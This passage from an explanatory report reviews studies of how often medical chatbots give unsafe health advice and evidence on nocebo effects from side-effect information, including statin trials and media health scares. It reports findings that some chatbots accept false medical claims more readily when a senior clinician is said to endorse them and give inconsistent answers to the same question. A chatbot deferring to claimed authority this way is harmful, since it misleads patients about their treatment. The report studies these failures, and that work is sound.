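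The rates may overstate the risk when doctors ask the questions. The grading model tends to mark an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may arrange without being told. A patient is less likely to fill those gaps. Patients would also describe their cases less well than doctors, so a chatbot that performs well on NOHARM could do worse with them. But these were puzzling cases that a doctor had already decided to refer, and most patients' questions are simpler. Wu and colleagues say that the figures are not rates of real clinical events.

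### Why the rates differ

The table sets out the main tests side by side.

| Test | Source of the questions | Who judged | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Common searches by patients | One physician per question | Below a specialist's standard | 22–43% |
| | | | Could harm someone who acted on it | 5–13% |
| Mingole and colleagues | Competition entries, with a prize for harmful answers | One physician per answer | Harm score of 3 or more out of 5 | 33% |
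| *BMJ Open* audit | Prompts written to strain the models | The researchers, using set criteria | Somewhat or highly problematic | 50% |
| | | | Highly problematic | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors consulting specialists | Three physicians per action, then a grading model | Potential for severe harm | 3–25% |
| Omar and colleagues | Texts containing a false claim | Comparison with the known false claim | Accepted the claim | 32% |

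Some of the disagreement between estimates comes from comparing different grades of error. Rates of any substantial fault range from 22% to 50%, while rates of serious faults range from 3% to 25%. Headlines that half of chatbot answers are problematic and that 5% are unsafe can therefore both be accurate.

Much of the remaining difference in rates comes from which chatbot was tested. In HealthAdvice, where the same physicians judged answers to the same questions, the least safe chatbot gave 2.7 times as many unsafe answers as the safest. In NOHARM, the gap between the best and worst systems was more than eightfold. The type of text also matters. Omar and colleagues found that chatbots failed to catch false claims five times as often in hospital notes as in Reddit posts. The rules for raters also have an effect, although no study has measured its size. In HealthAdvice, one cautious physician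 can label an answer unsafe, while in NOHARM one dissenter can keep an error from counting as severe.

The HealthAdvice range of 5% to 13% unsafe answers is the best starting estimate for ordinary requests for advice, because its questions are closest to those patients ask. The range is probably too high for the best current models, and it could be too low for conversations where the user starts with a false belief.

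### When people use the chatbot themselves

All these tests measure the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that tested people and models together. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. One group used whatever sources they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. The other three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively.

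Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

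In the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, down from 95%, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users began with incomplete information, and in seven of those they supplied more later. Users also left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

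Compared with people using their usual sources, the chatbot users were no better or worse at choosing what to do, although the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. They were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition; the comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. For decisions about where to seek care, the trial therefore provides little evidence that these chatbots added harm beyond the risk of using a search engine, and no evidence that they helped.

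The models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill or frightened. They were also deciding what to do about a new symptom, which is different from deciding whether to keep taking a long-term medicine. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better alone but say it is unclear whether their users will. In a later randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans for NOHARM cases, but the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them. This suggests that some of the gap will remain, since patients will probably miss useful advice too.

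The trial also suggests that simulated patients and exam questions are poor substitutes for real users. When Bean and colleagues repeated it with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores on individual scenarios did not predict which ones people would find difficult. Exam scores were no better a guide, since models scored above 80% on some topics where their users scored below 20%.

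### Different answers to the same question

Two participants in the Oxford trial sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Challenges of Auditing*, a study from Agrawal's group at Duke. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and asked GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each one three times, in fresh sessions. For every pair of answers, they divided the number of clinical ideas in both, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals, by the number in either. The average for repeated answers was about 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4, so two answers with ten ideas each would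 share about eight. The sources varied more. Repeated answers from GPT-5.4 had only about 17% of their web pages in common.

Pu and colleagues did not judge which answers were right, and a missing idea may be trivial. Still, their results show a weakness in asking each question only once. If a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to a particular question one time in ten, a single trial will miss the danger nine times out of ten. Over hundreds of questions, the average error rate will still be about right, but the test will not reliably identify which questions draw unsafe answers. Yang and colleagues found that only eight of their 71 studies had checked whether repeated answers agreed.

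Changes in wording add to the variation. In NOHARM, every model's score fell when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference. Omar and colleagues found that models accepted more false claims when the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed them. When the prompt said many people believed the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. A chatbot may therefore be less likely to question a patient's misunderstanding if the patient writes "my doctor told me" than if the patient writes "everyone says".

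Results can also depend on how researchers reach a model. Large tests usually send questions through an API, a connection for computer programs, while patients use an app or website with its own hidden instructions. Pu and colleagues found only small differences in clinical content between the two, but larger ones in behaviour. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers in ChatGPT and 54% through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. This suggests that newer models often ask for more details, and failing to do so was the most common problem in HealthAdvice. But API tests can give too high or too low an estimate of how often patients see such questions. When Wu and colleagues entered NOHARM cases by hand into clinical products, the products scored lower than they had through their APIs in every available comparison, although the two sets of tests took place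 at different times.

Families may also get a different service than patients do. Pu and colleagues tried ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions, on the same 50 questions. It failed to activate for eight, all about another person's health.

### Answers about side effects

None of these studies focused on drug side effects, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how often chatbots get that subject wrong. Several include some material on medicines. In HealthAdvice, for example, a mother received an answer from Llama that most painkillers are safe while breastfeeding, although opioids can cause breathing problems in the baby. That answer understated a risk, whereas the tests include little on the opposite mistake, misattribution, which means blaming a drug for harm it didn't cause.

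Their definitions of harm would also exclude some of those mistakes. NOHARM scores only actions, so a chatbot that told a man his statin caused his aching thighs would be marked down only if it also advised something harmful, such as stopping the drug. A HealthAdvice physician could mark the claim as false content. But both HealthAdvice and the *BMJ Open* audit define harm by what could happen if someone followed the advice, and a patient can suffer a nocebo effect without following any advice.

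## Testing whether side-effect information causes symptoms

Measuring the nocebo effects of chatbots' answers requires knowing whether, and how often, reading about a side effect causes symptoms. The evidence comes from trials of tablets and vaccines, and from experiments in which researchers, not chatbots, supplied the information.

### How an expectation becomes a symptom

Suppose a woman reads that her new tablets cause headaches, so she expects one. She pays closer attention to her head than usual and notices a dull ache that she would have ignored a week earlier. She misattributes the ache to the tablet, which makes her more certain that the next tablet will cause a headache too. After a few days, taking a tablet may be enough to bring one on.

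Expectation can also change how strong pain feels. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) describes an experiment in which an inert treatment worsened pain more when it was labeled expensive than when it was labeled cheap. Brain scans linked the effect to changes in the connections between the front of the brain, the brainstem and the spinal cord.

People learn what to expect from past experience. In conditioning experiments, researchers repeatedly pair a harmless signal, such as a coloured light, with a painful stimulus, until a milder stimulus hurts more when the light is on. One session can work about as well as four. People also learn by watching others. *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects* (Grosso, Barbiani and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 reviews, one of which ranks seeing other people with symptoms among the strongest predictors of nocebo effects, along with an explicit suggestion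 that symptoms will follow. A daughter who tells her father that statins ruined her legs may therefore affect him as much as a chatbot does.

The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. In a series of experiments, Rooney (2024), *Exploring the Contribution of Expectancy, Anxiety, and Attention to Nocebo Effects*, found strong evidence that expectation links learning to increased pain, but no strong evidence that attention made the effect larger or smaller. The step in which the woman monitors her head is therefore plausible but unproven.

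### Why a placebo group is not enough

The nocebo response is every adverse event that people on placebo report, including symptoms they would have had anyway. The nocebo effect is only the part that expectation causes. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that takes nothing:

nocebo effect = rate on placebo − rate with no treatment

If 30 of 100 people on placebo and 22 of 100 untreated people have a headache in a month, the nocebo response is 30 per 100 and the nocebo effect is the difference, 8 per 100.

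Few trials include an untreated group. Howick, Webster and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients*, gathered reviews covering 1,271 trials and about 250,000 people on placebo. In the median review, 49% of people on placebo reported an adverse event. Only 15 trials had usable figures for an untreated group, and in those, 6.5% of people on placebo reported an adverse event, compared with 4.3% of untreated people. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Fourteen of the 15 trials tested acupuncture, where the placebo is a sham procedure that may itself cause some discomfort. Howick and colleagues conclude that untreated illness cannot explain all the adverse events in placebo groups, but these 15 trials support that conclusion only weakly.

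*Experimental Assessment of Nocebo Effects and Nocebo Side Effects* (Faasse, Helfer and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that up to 97% of the side effects people report are not caused by the drug. That estimate covers the whole nocebo response, which combines nocebo effects with misattributed everyday symptoms, so it does not measure how many symptoms would disappear if nobody expected them.

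### SAMSON: statin, placebo or no tablet

SAMSON, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), is the trial that best separates symptoms caused by the drug from those caused by expectation and those that would have occurred anyway. It recruited 60 people in the UK who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms, mostly muscle aches, that began within two weeks of starting. Most had tried at least two statins.

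Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained a statin (atorvastatin, 20 mg), four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The trial was double-blind for the statin and placebo tablets, but anyone could see when a bottle was empty. Every day, participants used a phone app to score their symptoms from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable, then carry on with the next bottle. Forty-nine people completed the year.

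| Type of month | Mean symptom score | What can contribute to the score |
|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 8.0 | Everyday symptoms |
| Placebo | 15.4 | Everyday symptoms and the effect of taking a tablet |
| Statin | 16.3 | Everyday symptoms, the effect of taking a tablet and the drug |

Participants felt about twice as bad in tablet months as in months without tablets, but chance could easily explain the small difference between statin and placebo. The team expressed the result as a nocebo ratio:

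nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablet) ÷ (statin − no tablet) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms these people had on a statin therefore also appeared on placebo. The empty bottles were needed to calculate this, because without them, everyday aches might have accounted for the entire placebo score of 15.4.

Because of their symptoms, 23 of the 60 participants stopped at least one month of placebo early, and 26 stopped a month of statin early. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with placebo. Rapid relief after stopping therefore does not prove that the drug caused the symptoms.

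Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant had intense symptoms all year, whatever the bottle contained. Another had almost none, despite having previously given up two statins. A third felt similarly worse on statin and placebo tablets, as a nocebo effect would produce. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) add in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* that one participant may have had a true side effect of the statin. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again.

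### How far the 90% figure goes

The ratio is less precise than it looks. The team had planned to calculate one for each participant and average the results, but some people had about the same symptoms on a statin as on no tablet, which made the denominator close to zero. Someone who scored 9 on placebo, 5.1 on the statin and 5 on no tablet would have a ratio of 40. The planned method gave an average of 2.2, with a plausible range from −62 to 67. On an independent statistician's advice, the team pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio, and reported both results.

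The pooled ratio has no published range. A rough calculation from the reported P value puts the statin's own contribution between zero and about three points, and at three points the ratio would be about 0.7. The nocebo effect may also be somewhat smaller than 7.4 points. When someone stopped their tablets early, the team estimated how bad their symptoms would have been for the rest of the month. These estimates may be too high because people tend to stop when their symptoms are worst. Only the scores for months with tablets could be inflated this way, since nobody could stop early in a month without them.

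The ratio also applies only to people like the participants. All of them had already reacted badly to statins, so the ratio does not show that 90% of symptoms in all statin users are nocebo effects. People who tolerate statins may have no nocebo effect. The trial excluded people with previous dangerous reactions and those whose symptoms took longer than two weeks to appear. It tested one statin at one dose.

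SAMSON's larger limitation for judging chatbots is that it did not vary what participants knew about statins. All of them had bad experiences with the tablets before the trial, and their memories of these may have shaped their expectations more than anything they had read. The trial shows that taking a tablet can cause symptoms in people who expect them, but it did not test whether information alone can create that expectation.

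### StatinWISE and ASCOT-LLA

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, StatinWISE. Like SAMSON, it was a series of blinded n-of-1 trials, in which a single patient alternates between drug and placebo. The 200 participants came from general practices in England and Wales and had stopped a statin, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was due to take atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three, and to score muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each period.

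Among the 151 people with scores for both, symptom scores were 0.11 points better in the statin periods than in the placebo periods. The plausible range is from 0.36 points better to 0.14 points worse, so any average effect of the drug is probably very small. Eighty people withdrew, which could have hidden a problem, but similar numbers left because of intolerable muscle symptoms during statin periods (18) and placebo periods (13). Of the 113 who discussed their results at the end, 17 had scored at least one point worse on the statin. Some of those differences will be due to chance, and some may reflect real intolerance.

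StatinWISE confirms SAMSON's finding that the drug added little to patients' symptoms. But because StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, it cannot show how much of the remaining pain was a nocebo effect and how much was ordinary aching.

Gupta, Thompson and colleagues compared the two phases of a statin trial in *Adverse events associated with un-blinded, but not with blinded, statin therapy*. The trial, ASCOT-LLA, tested atorvastatin in about 10,000 people with high blood pressure. In the first phase, which lasted a median of 3.3 years, nobody knew who was taking the statin. Each year, 2.03% of people on the statin and 2.00% of those on placebo reported muscle problems. The trial stopped early because the drug was working. Patients then learned which tablets they had been taking, and the researchers offered everyone the statin. Over the next 2.2 years, 1.26% of users reported muscle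 problems each year, compared with 0.90% of non-users. The estimated rate was 1.41 times as high among users, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 1.79.

In absolute terms, the difference was about 36 reports per 10,000 people a year. This figure may be more realistic for ordinary patients than any from SAMSON, because few people in this trial had taken a statin before. It could be higher today, since the trial ended in 2004, before claims about statin side effects became so common.

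But the open phase was not randomised. About two-thirds of patients chose the statin, and they may have differed from the rest. Adjusting for age, sex, smoking and other characteristics barely changed the result. People who had reported the studied symptoms during the blinded phase were slightly less likely to choose the statin, which should have narrowed the gap between users and non-users. Patients who knew they were taking the statin may also have been more willing to mention muscle pain to a doctor who knew it too, which could explain the extra reports. Reports of sleep problems, erectile dysfunction and poor memory did not increase among users.

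### Why the vaccine figures are too high

The most quoted figures on nocebo responses come from COVID-19 vaccine trials. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) pooled 12 trials with 45,380 participants. It separates local events, such as a sore arm, from systemic events, such as headache and fatigue. After the first dose, 35.2% of placebo recipients reported at least one systemic event, compared with 46.3% of vaccine recipients. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 76%, the share of systemic events that Haas and colleagues attribute to nocebo responses. After the second dose, the figures were 31.8% and 61.4%, for a share of 52%.

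These shares overstate the nocebo effect because they describe the nocebo response, which includes symptoms people would have had anyway. Headaches and tiredness are common in any week, and the trials had no group that went without an injection. If 25% of people would have reported a symptom that week anyway, about 10 of the 35 percentage points would be a nocebo effect, or 22% of the vaccine group's figure instead of 76%. If 35% would have reported one anyway, the nocebo effect would be close to zero. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that such symptoms might have occurred without any treatment.

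Trial staff asked about particular symptoms from a list, which may have raised the background further because lists can prompt people to report things they would not have mentioned. Howick and colleagues found four reviews with information on this. In one, the odds of reporting an event were 2.6 times as high with a list, but the others found little or no consistent difference.

The share fell from 76% to 52% mainly because vaccine reports rose sharply after the second dose, which probably provoked a stronger immune reaction. Placebo reports fell only slightly, so the drop does not mean that people's expectations improved. Any such share depends on how many symptoms the product itself causes, so a treatment with few true side effects will have a high share even if the nocebo effect is small. This is also partly why SAMSON's ratio is so high.

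### Experiments that vary the information

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to receive a warning or not, then compare their symptoms. This test doesn't need an untreated group, because random assignment makes everyday aches equally common in both groups. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 nocebo experiments in patients, several of which varied information in this way. The table lists four of them and an older comparison of aspirin consent forms that Howick and colleagues describe.

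| Treatment | People | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silodosin, a prostate drug | 120 men, randomised | Warning about sexual side effects, or none | 43.3% of warned men reported reduced semen volume, against 13.3% |
| Acupuncture for back pain | 152 adults, randomised | Intense or milder briefing on side effects | 1.31 times as many side effects after the intense briefing (range 0.94 to 1.82) |
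| Psychiatric medicines | 116 outpatients, not randomised | Detailed side-effect information, or none | Uninformed patients reported more side effects and stopped more often |
| Inert smell | 17 people with asthma | Whether researchers presented the smell as harmful | More airway inflammation with the harmful description, but no significant change in breathing tests |
| Aspirin or sulfinpyrazone for angina | Trial patients at several hospitals | Whether the consent form mentioned stomach side effects | Six times as many withdrew over minor stomach symptoms where the form mentioned them |

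The silodosin trial most closely resembles what happens when a patient looks up a new medicine. One true statement about a side effect more than tripled reports of it. But silodosin can itself reduce semen volume, and men in both groups took it, so some of the warned men may have noticed or mentioned a real change that the others overlooked. The trial shows that the warning increased reports, but not how many of the extra reports were nocebo effects.

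In the aspirin comparison, doctors diagnosed ulcers and bleeding about equally often whichever form patients had signed, so the warning seems to have affected only the symptoms that patients judged for themselves. But the hospitals chose which form to use, and they may have differed in other ways.

The acupuncture result is compatible with no effect or with an increase of up to 82%. The psychiatric study had the opposite result, perhaps because patients who knew what to expect found the symptoms less alarming. That study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start. Together, the experiments show that side-effect information can increase the number of symptoms people report, but they don't support using a single multiplier for every warning. The wording of a risk probably matters too.

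### The average size of the effect

To combine experiments that use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size, *g*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. *The Nocebo Effect Across Health Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis of 130 experiments, found an average *g* of 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of people in the nocebo group would feel worse than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

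Stein, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Moderators of nocebo effects in controlled experiments*, found almost the same average, 0.50, in 105 experiments with 5,017 participants. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Conditioning and sham stimulation produced large effects. Spoken or written suggestions, the method closest to reading a chatbot's answer, produced moderate effects, as did watching others.

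Neither average can be converted into the probability needed to estimate how often an AI answer leads to harm. A *g* of 0.5 could mean that everyone feels slightly worse, or that most people feel no different and a few feel terrible. Most people with slightly stronger aches will keep taking their tablets, but the few who feel terrible may stop.

The laboratory effects can outlast the first session. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, tested healthy volunteers twice, a week apart. According to Pain News Network's *The Nocebo Effect*, people in the nocebo group rated their pain 11.3 points higher than the control group on the first day and 8.9 points higher a week later. The placebo group, which expected relief, rated their pain only 4.2 and 4.6 points lower than the control group. A frightening chatbot answer may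 therefore do more harm than a reassuring one does good. But the study followed people for only a week, whereas people take statins for years.

### Do people feel more, or only report more?

A warned patient might mention an ache that an unwarned patient doesn't, even though both feel the same. Church and colleagues found stronger evidence of effects on people's own ratings than on physical measurements, as we would expect if warnings changed what people report rather than what they feel. In people with neck pain, for example, negative expectations prevented the improvement in pain that other groups had, but did not significantly change disability or range of movement.

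Some physical measurements did change. The asthma experiment found more inflammation in the airways, and the neck pain study found higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. One experiment in Parkinson's disease found that negative expectations affected patients' movement when they were off their medication, but another, in patients whose main symptom was tremor, found no overall effect. These studies are small, but together they make it unlikely that the nocebo effect is only a change in how patients report symptoms. Many of SAMSON's participants also acted on their symptoms, stopping their tablets to get relief.

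How much this objection matters depends on the harm being counted. In a measure of how much pain a chatbot causes, extra reporting without extra pain should not count. But a patient who stops a statin loses its protection whether his pain grew or only seemed more significant, and he takes up the same amount of his doctor's time. Church and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 690 adults imagined taking a fictitious medicine. About a quarter blamed it for a symptom, and the odds of intending to stop it were eight times as high among those who did. Intentions about an imaginary drug are weak evidence of what patients do, but nobody in the experiment had any symptoms, so blame alone was enough for people to intend to stop.

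### Are the volunteers unusual?

People who volunteer for these experiments could be more suggestible than most patients. The meta-analysis *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding* found that suggestible people have larger nocebo effects, but the link is weak. A sample with too many suggestible people would therefore exaggerate the average effect only modestly. Age and sex also seem to matter little in the experiments that Church and colleagues reviewed, while beliefs about medicines matter more.

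The selection of patients is a bigger problem. SAMSON and StatinWISE recruited people who had already had trouble with statins, and none of the 13 experiments in the Church review concerned heart disease or diabetes, two of the most common reasons for taking long-term medicines. People who ask a chatbot about side effects are also a selected group, and many may already be worried. This could make them more vulnerable to a bad answer, but it could also mean that the answer has little further effect, because they already expected the symptom.

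### From leaflets and researchers to chatbots

Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that AI-written text could strengthen both placebo and nocebo effects. Chatbots write fluently and confidently, which may make readers more likely to believe them, and people tend to treat them as if they had human competence and empathy. A confident error about a side effect could therefore lead readers to strongly expect it. Blease also expects some patients to become anxious because they distrust the technology, and suggests that chatbots could reduce nocebo effects by presenting risks in a more balanced way. The article, published in August 2025, is mainly about mental health care. Blease described its argument as exploratory and wrote that direct evidence was still lacking.

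The experiments on warnings offer some support for the argument, since a chatbot's answer is also a verbal suggestion. A chatbot can also tell a person that his tablet is causing his symptom, which should encourage misattribution more than a leaflet's general list of side effects does. But people in the experiments usually heard the warning from a researcher or clinician, and many users only partly trust a chatbot. None of the 13 experiments in the Church review used a chatbot, so it is a guess whether a chatbot's answers have a stronger or weaker effect than those warnings, and by how much.

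### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would randomise the information and keep everything else the same. Researchers could recruit adults who do not need a statin and give each of them either a low-dose statin or a placebo for three months, without revealing which. Before the first tablet, each person would be in one of four groups:

- a chatbot conversation that describes only the side effects trials have confirmed, with their frequencies
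- a chatbot conversation that presents the whole product label as a list of side effects
- a printed leaflet with the same list
- a chatbot conversation about an unrelated health topic

Comparing the first two groups would show how much more harm a misleading answer does than an accurate one. Comparing the second and third would show whether delivering the text through a chatbot adds to its effect. The fourth group would show what happens without a warning, but the contrast would be weaker because participants would still need to hear about serious risks when they gave consent. The study would recruit people who don't need the drug, to avoid frightening patients away from a treatment that protects them. The researchers would explain the misleading answers afterwards.

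Before taking the first tablet, participants would record what symptoms they expected. They would then report any symptoms daily in their own words, without a checklist. Staff who did not know which group each participant was in would classify the reports and count leftover tablets, so the trial would measure whether participants stopped taking the tablets as well as whether they had symptoms.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate rule is:

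people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *g*²

The trial would need 64 people per group to detect an effect as large as the laboratory average of 0.5. One brief conversation could easily have a smaller effect, and detecting *g* = 0.2 would require 400 per group, or 1,600 in all, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

Results from healthy volunteers given an assigned conversation may not apply to patients asking their own questions. A second trial could follow people who have just received a prescription and randomly assign them to one of two accurate chatbots that handle side effects differently. This would be ethical in patients who need the drug, and it would include people like the man with aching thighs, who already has a symptom when he asks.

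## Measuring what health scares do to symptom reports and medicine use

A trial like that would take years, but news coverage has already exposed whole countries to alarming claims about medicines, and regulators, doctors and pharmacies have recorded what patients did next. Many of these episodes were health scares, meaning public alarm about a risk that is much smaller than it seems. They involved far more patients than any nocebo trial, and those patients were deciding on their own treatment.

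### News coverage as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes what people are exposed to, and researchers study the result. When a television programme attacks a drug, the drug itself does not change, so if many more patients then report symptoms or stop taking it, the coverage is a likely cause.

Comparing the numbers before and after can mislead, because medicine use changes all the time. An interrupted time series compares an outcome's trend before and after an event to estimate the event's effect. Researchers extend the earlier trend forward and measure the gap:

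effect = observed number − number expected from the earlier trend

Suppose 1,000 people stop taking a drug in January, and the monthly number rises by 10 each month. Without a scare, 1,060 people would stop in July. If a scare begins in July and 1,200 people stop that month, the scare led 140 more people to stop, not the 200 found by comparing July with January.

Patients' ages and smoking habits barely change from one month to the next, so they can't explain a sudden jump, though another event at the same time could. The method also can't show which patients saw the coverage, or whether patients or their doctors made the decision.

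A comparison group helps to rule out other explanations for a change in medicine use. At a White House briefing on 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol (Tylenol) because of a supposed link with autism, a claim the evidence did not support. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett then examined orders for the drug in US emergency departments until 7 December. Their records covered 88,857 visits by pregnant patients and 853,216 by women who were not pregnant, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing*. NPR's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) reports that orders for pregnant patients fell by 10%, while those for the other women did not change. The fall was steepest in the first month, at 16%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. A drug shortage would probably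 have affected both groups, so the briefing is the likely cause. The records don't show whether women declined the drug or doctors ordered it less.

### New Zealand's switch to a generic antidepressant

In 2017, New Zealand's medicines-buying agency, Pharmac, switched about 45,000 people taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic version. Between February and April 2018, three newspaper and online articles reported on patients who blamed the new tablets for suicidal thoughts, nausea and headaches. From September to November, the country's most-watched television news programme broadcast four items on the subject, each reaching 395,000 to 680,000 viewers.

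MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of suspected reactions sent to the national reporting centre. The centre received an average of six a month before any news coverage, about 25 a month around the print articles and 79 a month during the television coverage. Patients had switched tablets the year before, so the switch can't explain the timing.

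The team also compared three symptoms that the bulletins named with three that they did not. All six had been rare in earlier reports.

| Symptom | Named on television? | Reports a month before coverage | Reports a month once television named it, or during the television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| "Brain zaps" (electric-shock sensations) | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
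| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Only reports of suicidal thoughts clearly rose more than reports of other symptoms. Reports of dizziness rose as much as reports of brain zaps, so the coverage seems to have increased symptom reports in general. The evidence that people reported the particular symptoms they had heard about is weaker.

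The main analysis also covers a short period, comparing four months of television coverage with five months before any coverage. Monthly totals varied so much that the overall increase was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046). Television coverage was followed by about three times as many reports a month as print coverage, which MacKrill and colleagues attribute to viewers seeing patients describe their symptoms. But the newspapers published first, so some of the difference could be because the controversy was already growing.

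### The earlier thyroxine scare

Something similar had happened in New Zealand a decade earlier. In 2007, the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroxine tablet for people with an underactive thyroid, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance. Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the national reporting centre, shows that the centre received 14 reports about thyroxine between 1973 and the change, and 663 from October 2007 to the end of August 2008. Of those 663, 622 came after newspapers and television took up the story in mid-June 2008.

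In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. It rose from 12 to 15.5 after the third, but that increase could be chance. The second story increased reports of only the symptoms it had mentioned, which is better evidence of a specific effect than the venlafaxine figures. The response to the third may have been weaker because most of the people likely to react had already done so.

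By mid-2009, reports had fallen almost to their old level, although about 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new tablet. If the tablet itself had caused most of the symptoms, the reports should have continued, unless most of the patients who reacted badly were among the 20% using other brands.

### More symptoms, or only more reports?

A regulator hears about a reaction only if a patient has a symptom, someone blames the medicine for it, and someone files a report. News coverage can affect all three steps. One of the venlafaxine news items told viewers that more than 200 people had reported reactions, which may have prompted others to report symptoms that had started months earlier.

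If 1% of the 45,000 patients had suicidal thoughts in a given month, that would be 450 people, compared with 24 reports. The whole increase in reports could therefore have happened without anyone feeling worse. The reported increase could also be a large underestimate, since MacKrill and colleagues cite research suggesting that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach a national database.

The reporting centre was convinced that the thyroxine symptoms were real. Patients described them in their own words, with few phrases from the media, and some had given up activities or had scans before suspecting the tablet. In 30 reports, symptoms came back when the patient restarted it. This doesn't establish the cause, because participants in the SAMSON statin trial also had intense symptoms on placebo that eased when they stopped taking it. But a few reports included blood tests showing an underactive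 thyroid, which expectation is unlikely to produce. Some patients may have absorbed less of the hormone from the new tablet. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a similar change to Eltroxin there in 2011, after which clinicians saw patients with hormone problems before learning that the tablet had changed. Counting every report that follows media coverage as a nocebo effect would therefore overstate that effect and hide some true side effects.

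Hospital records have the same ambiguity as symptom forms, even though going to hospital takes more effort than filling in a form. On 11 March 2021, German media began reporting rare blood clots in the brain after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* (Asan, Kleine-Borgmann and colleagues, 2024) found that headache visits to one neurological emergency room rose from 53 in the five weeks before the coverage began to 144 in the five weeks after. Rising vaccination rates did not explain the increase, and none of the 144 visits led to a diagnosis of a clot. The researchers could not tell whether more people had headaches or more people with headaches went to hospital. Some of those visits were also a reasonable response to news of a real danger, since persistent headache is a warning sign of these clots.

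Records of medicine use avoid much of this problem, because they show what patients did rather than what they felt.

### Britain's statin controversy

In October 2013, *The BMJ* published two articles critical of statins, one of which suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk. Both took their side-effect rates from unblinded studies. People were claiming at the time that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients, a claim Reith and colleagues call misleading. The argument spread to the national media and peaked in March 2014.

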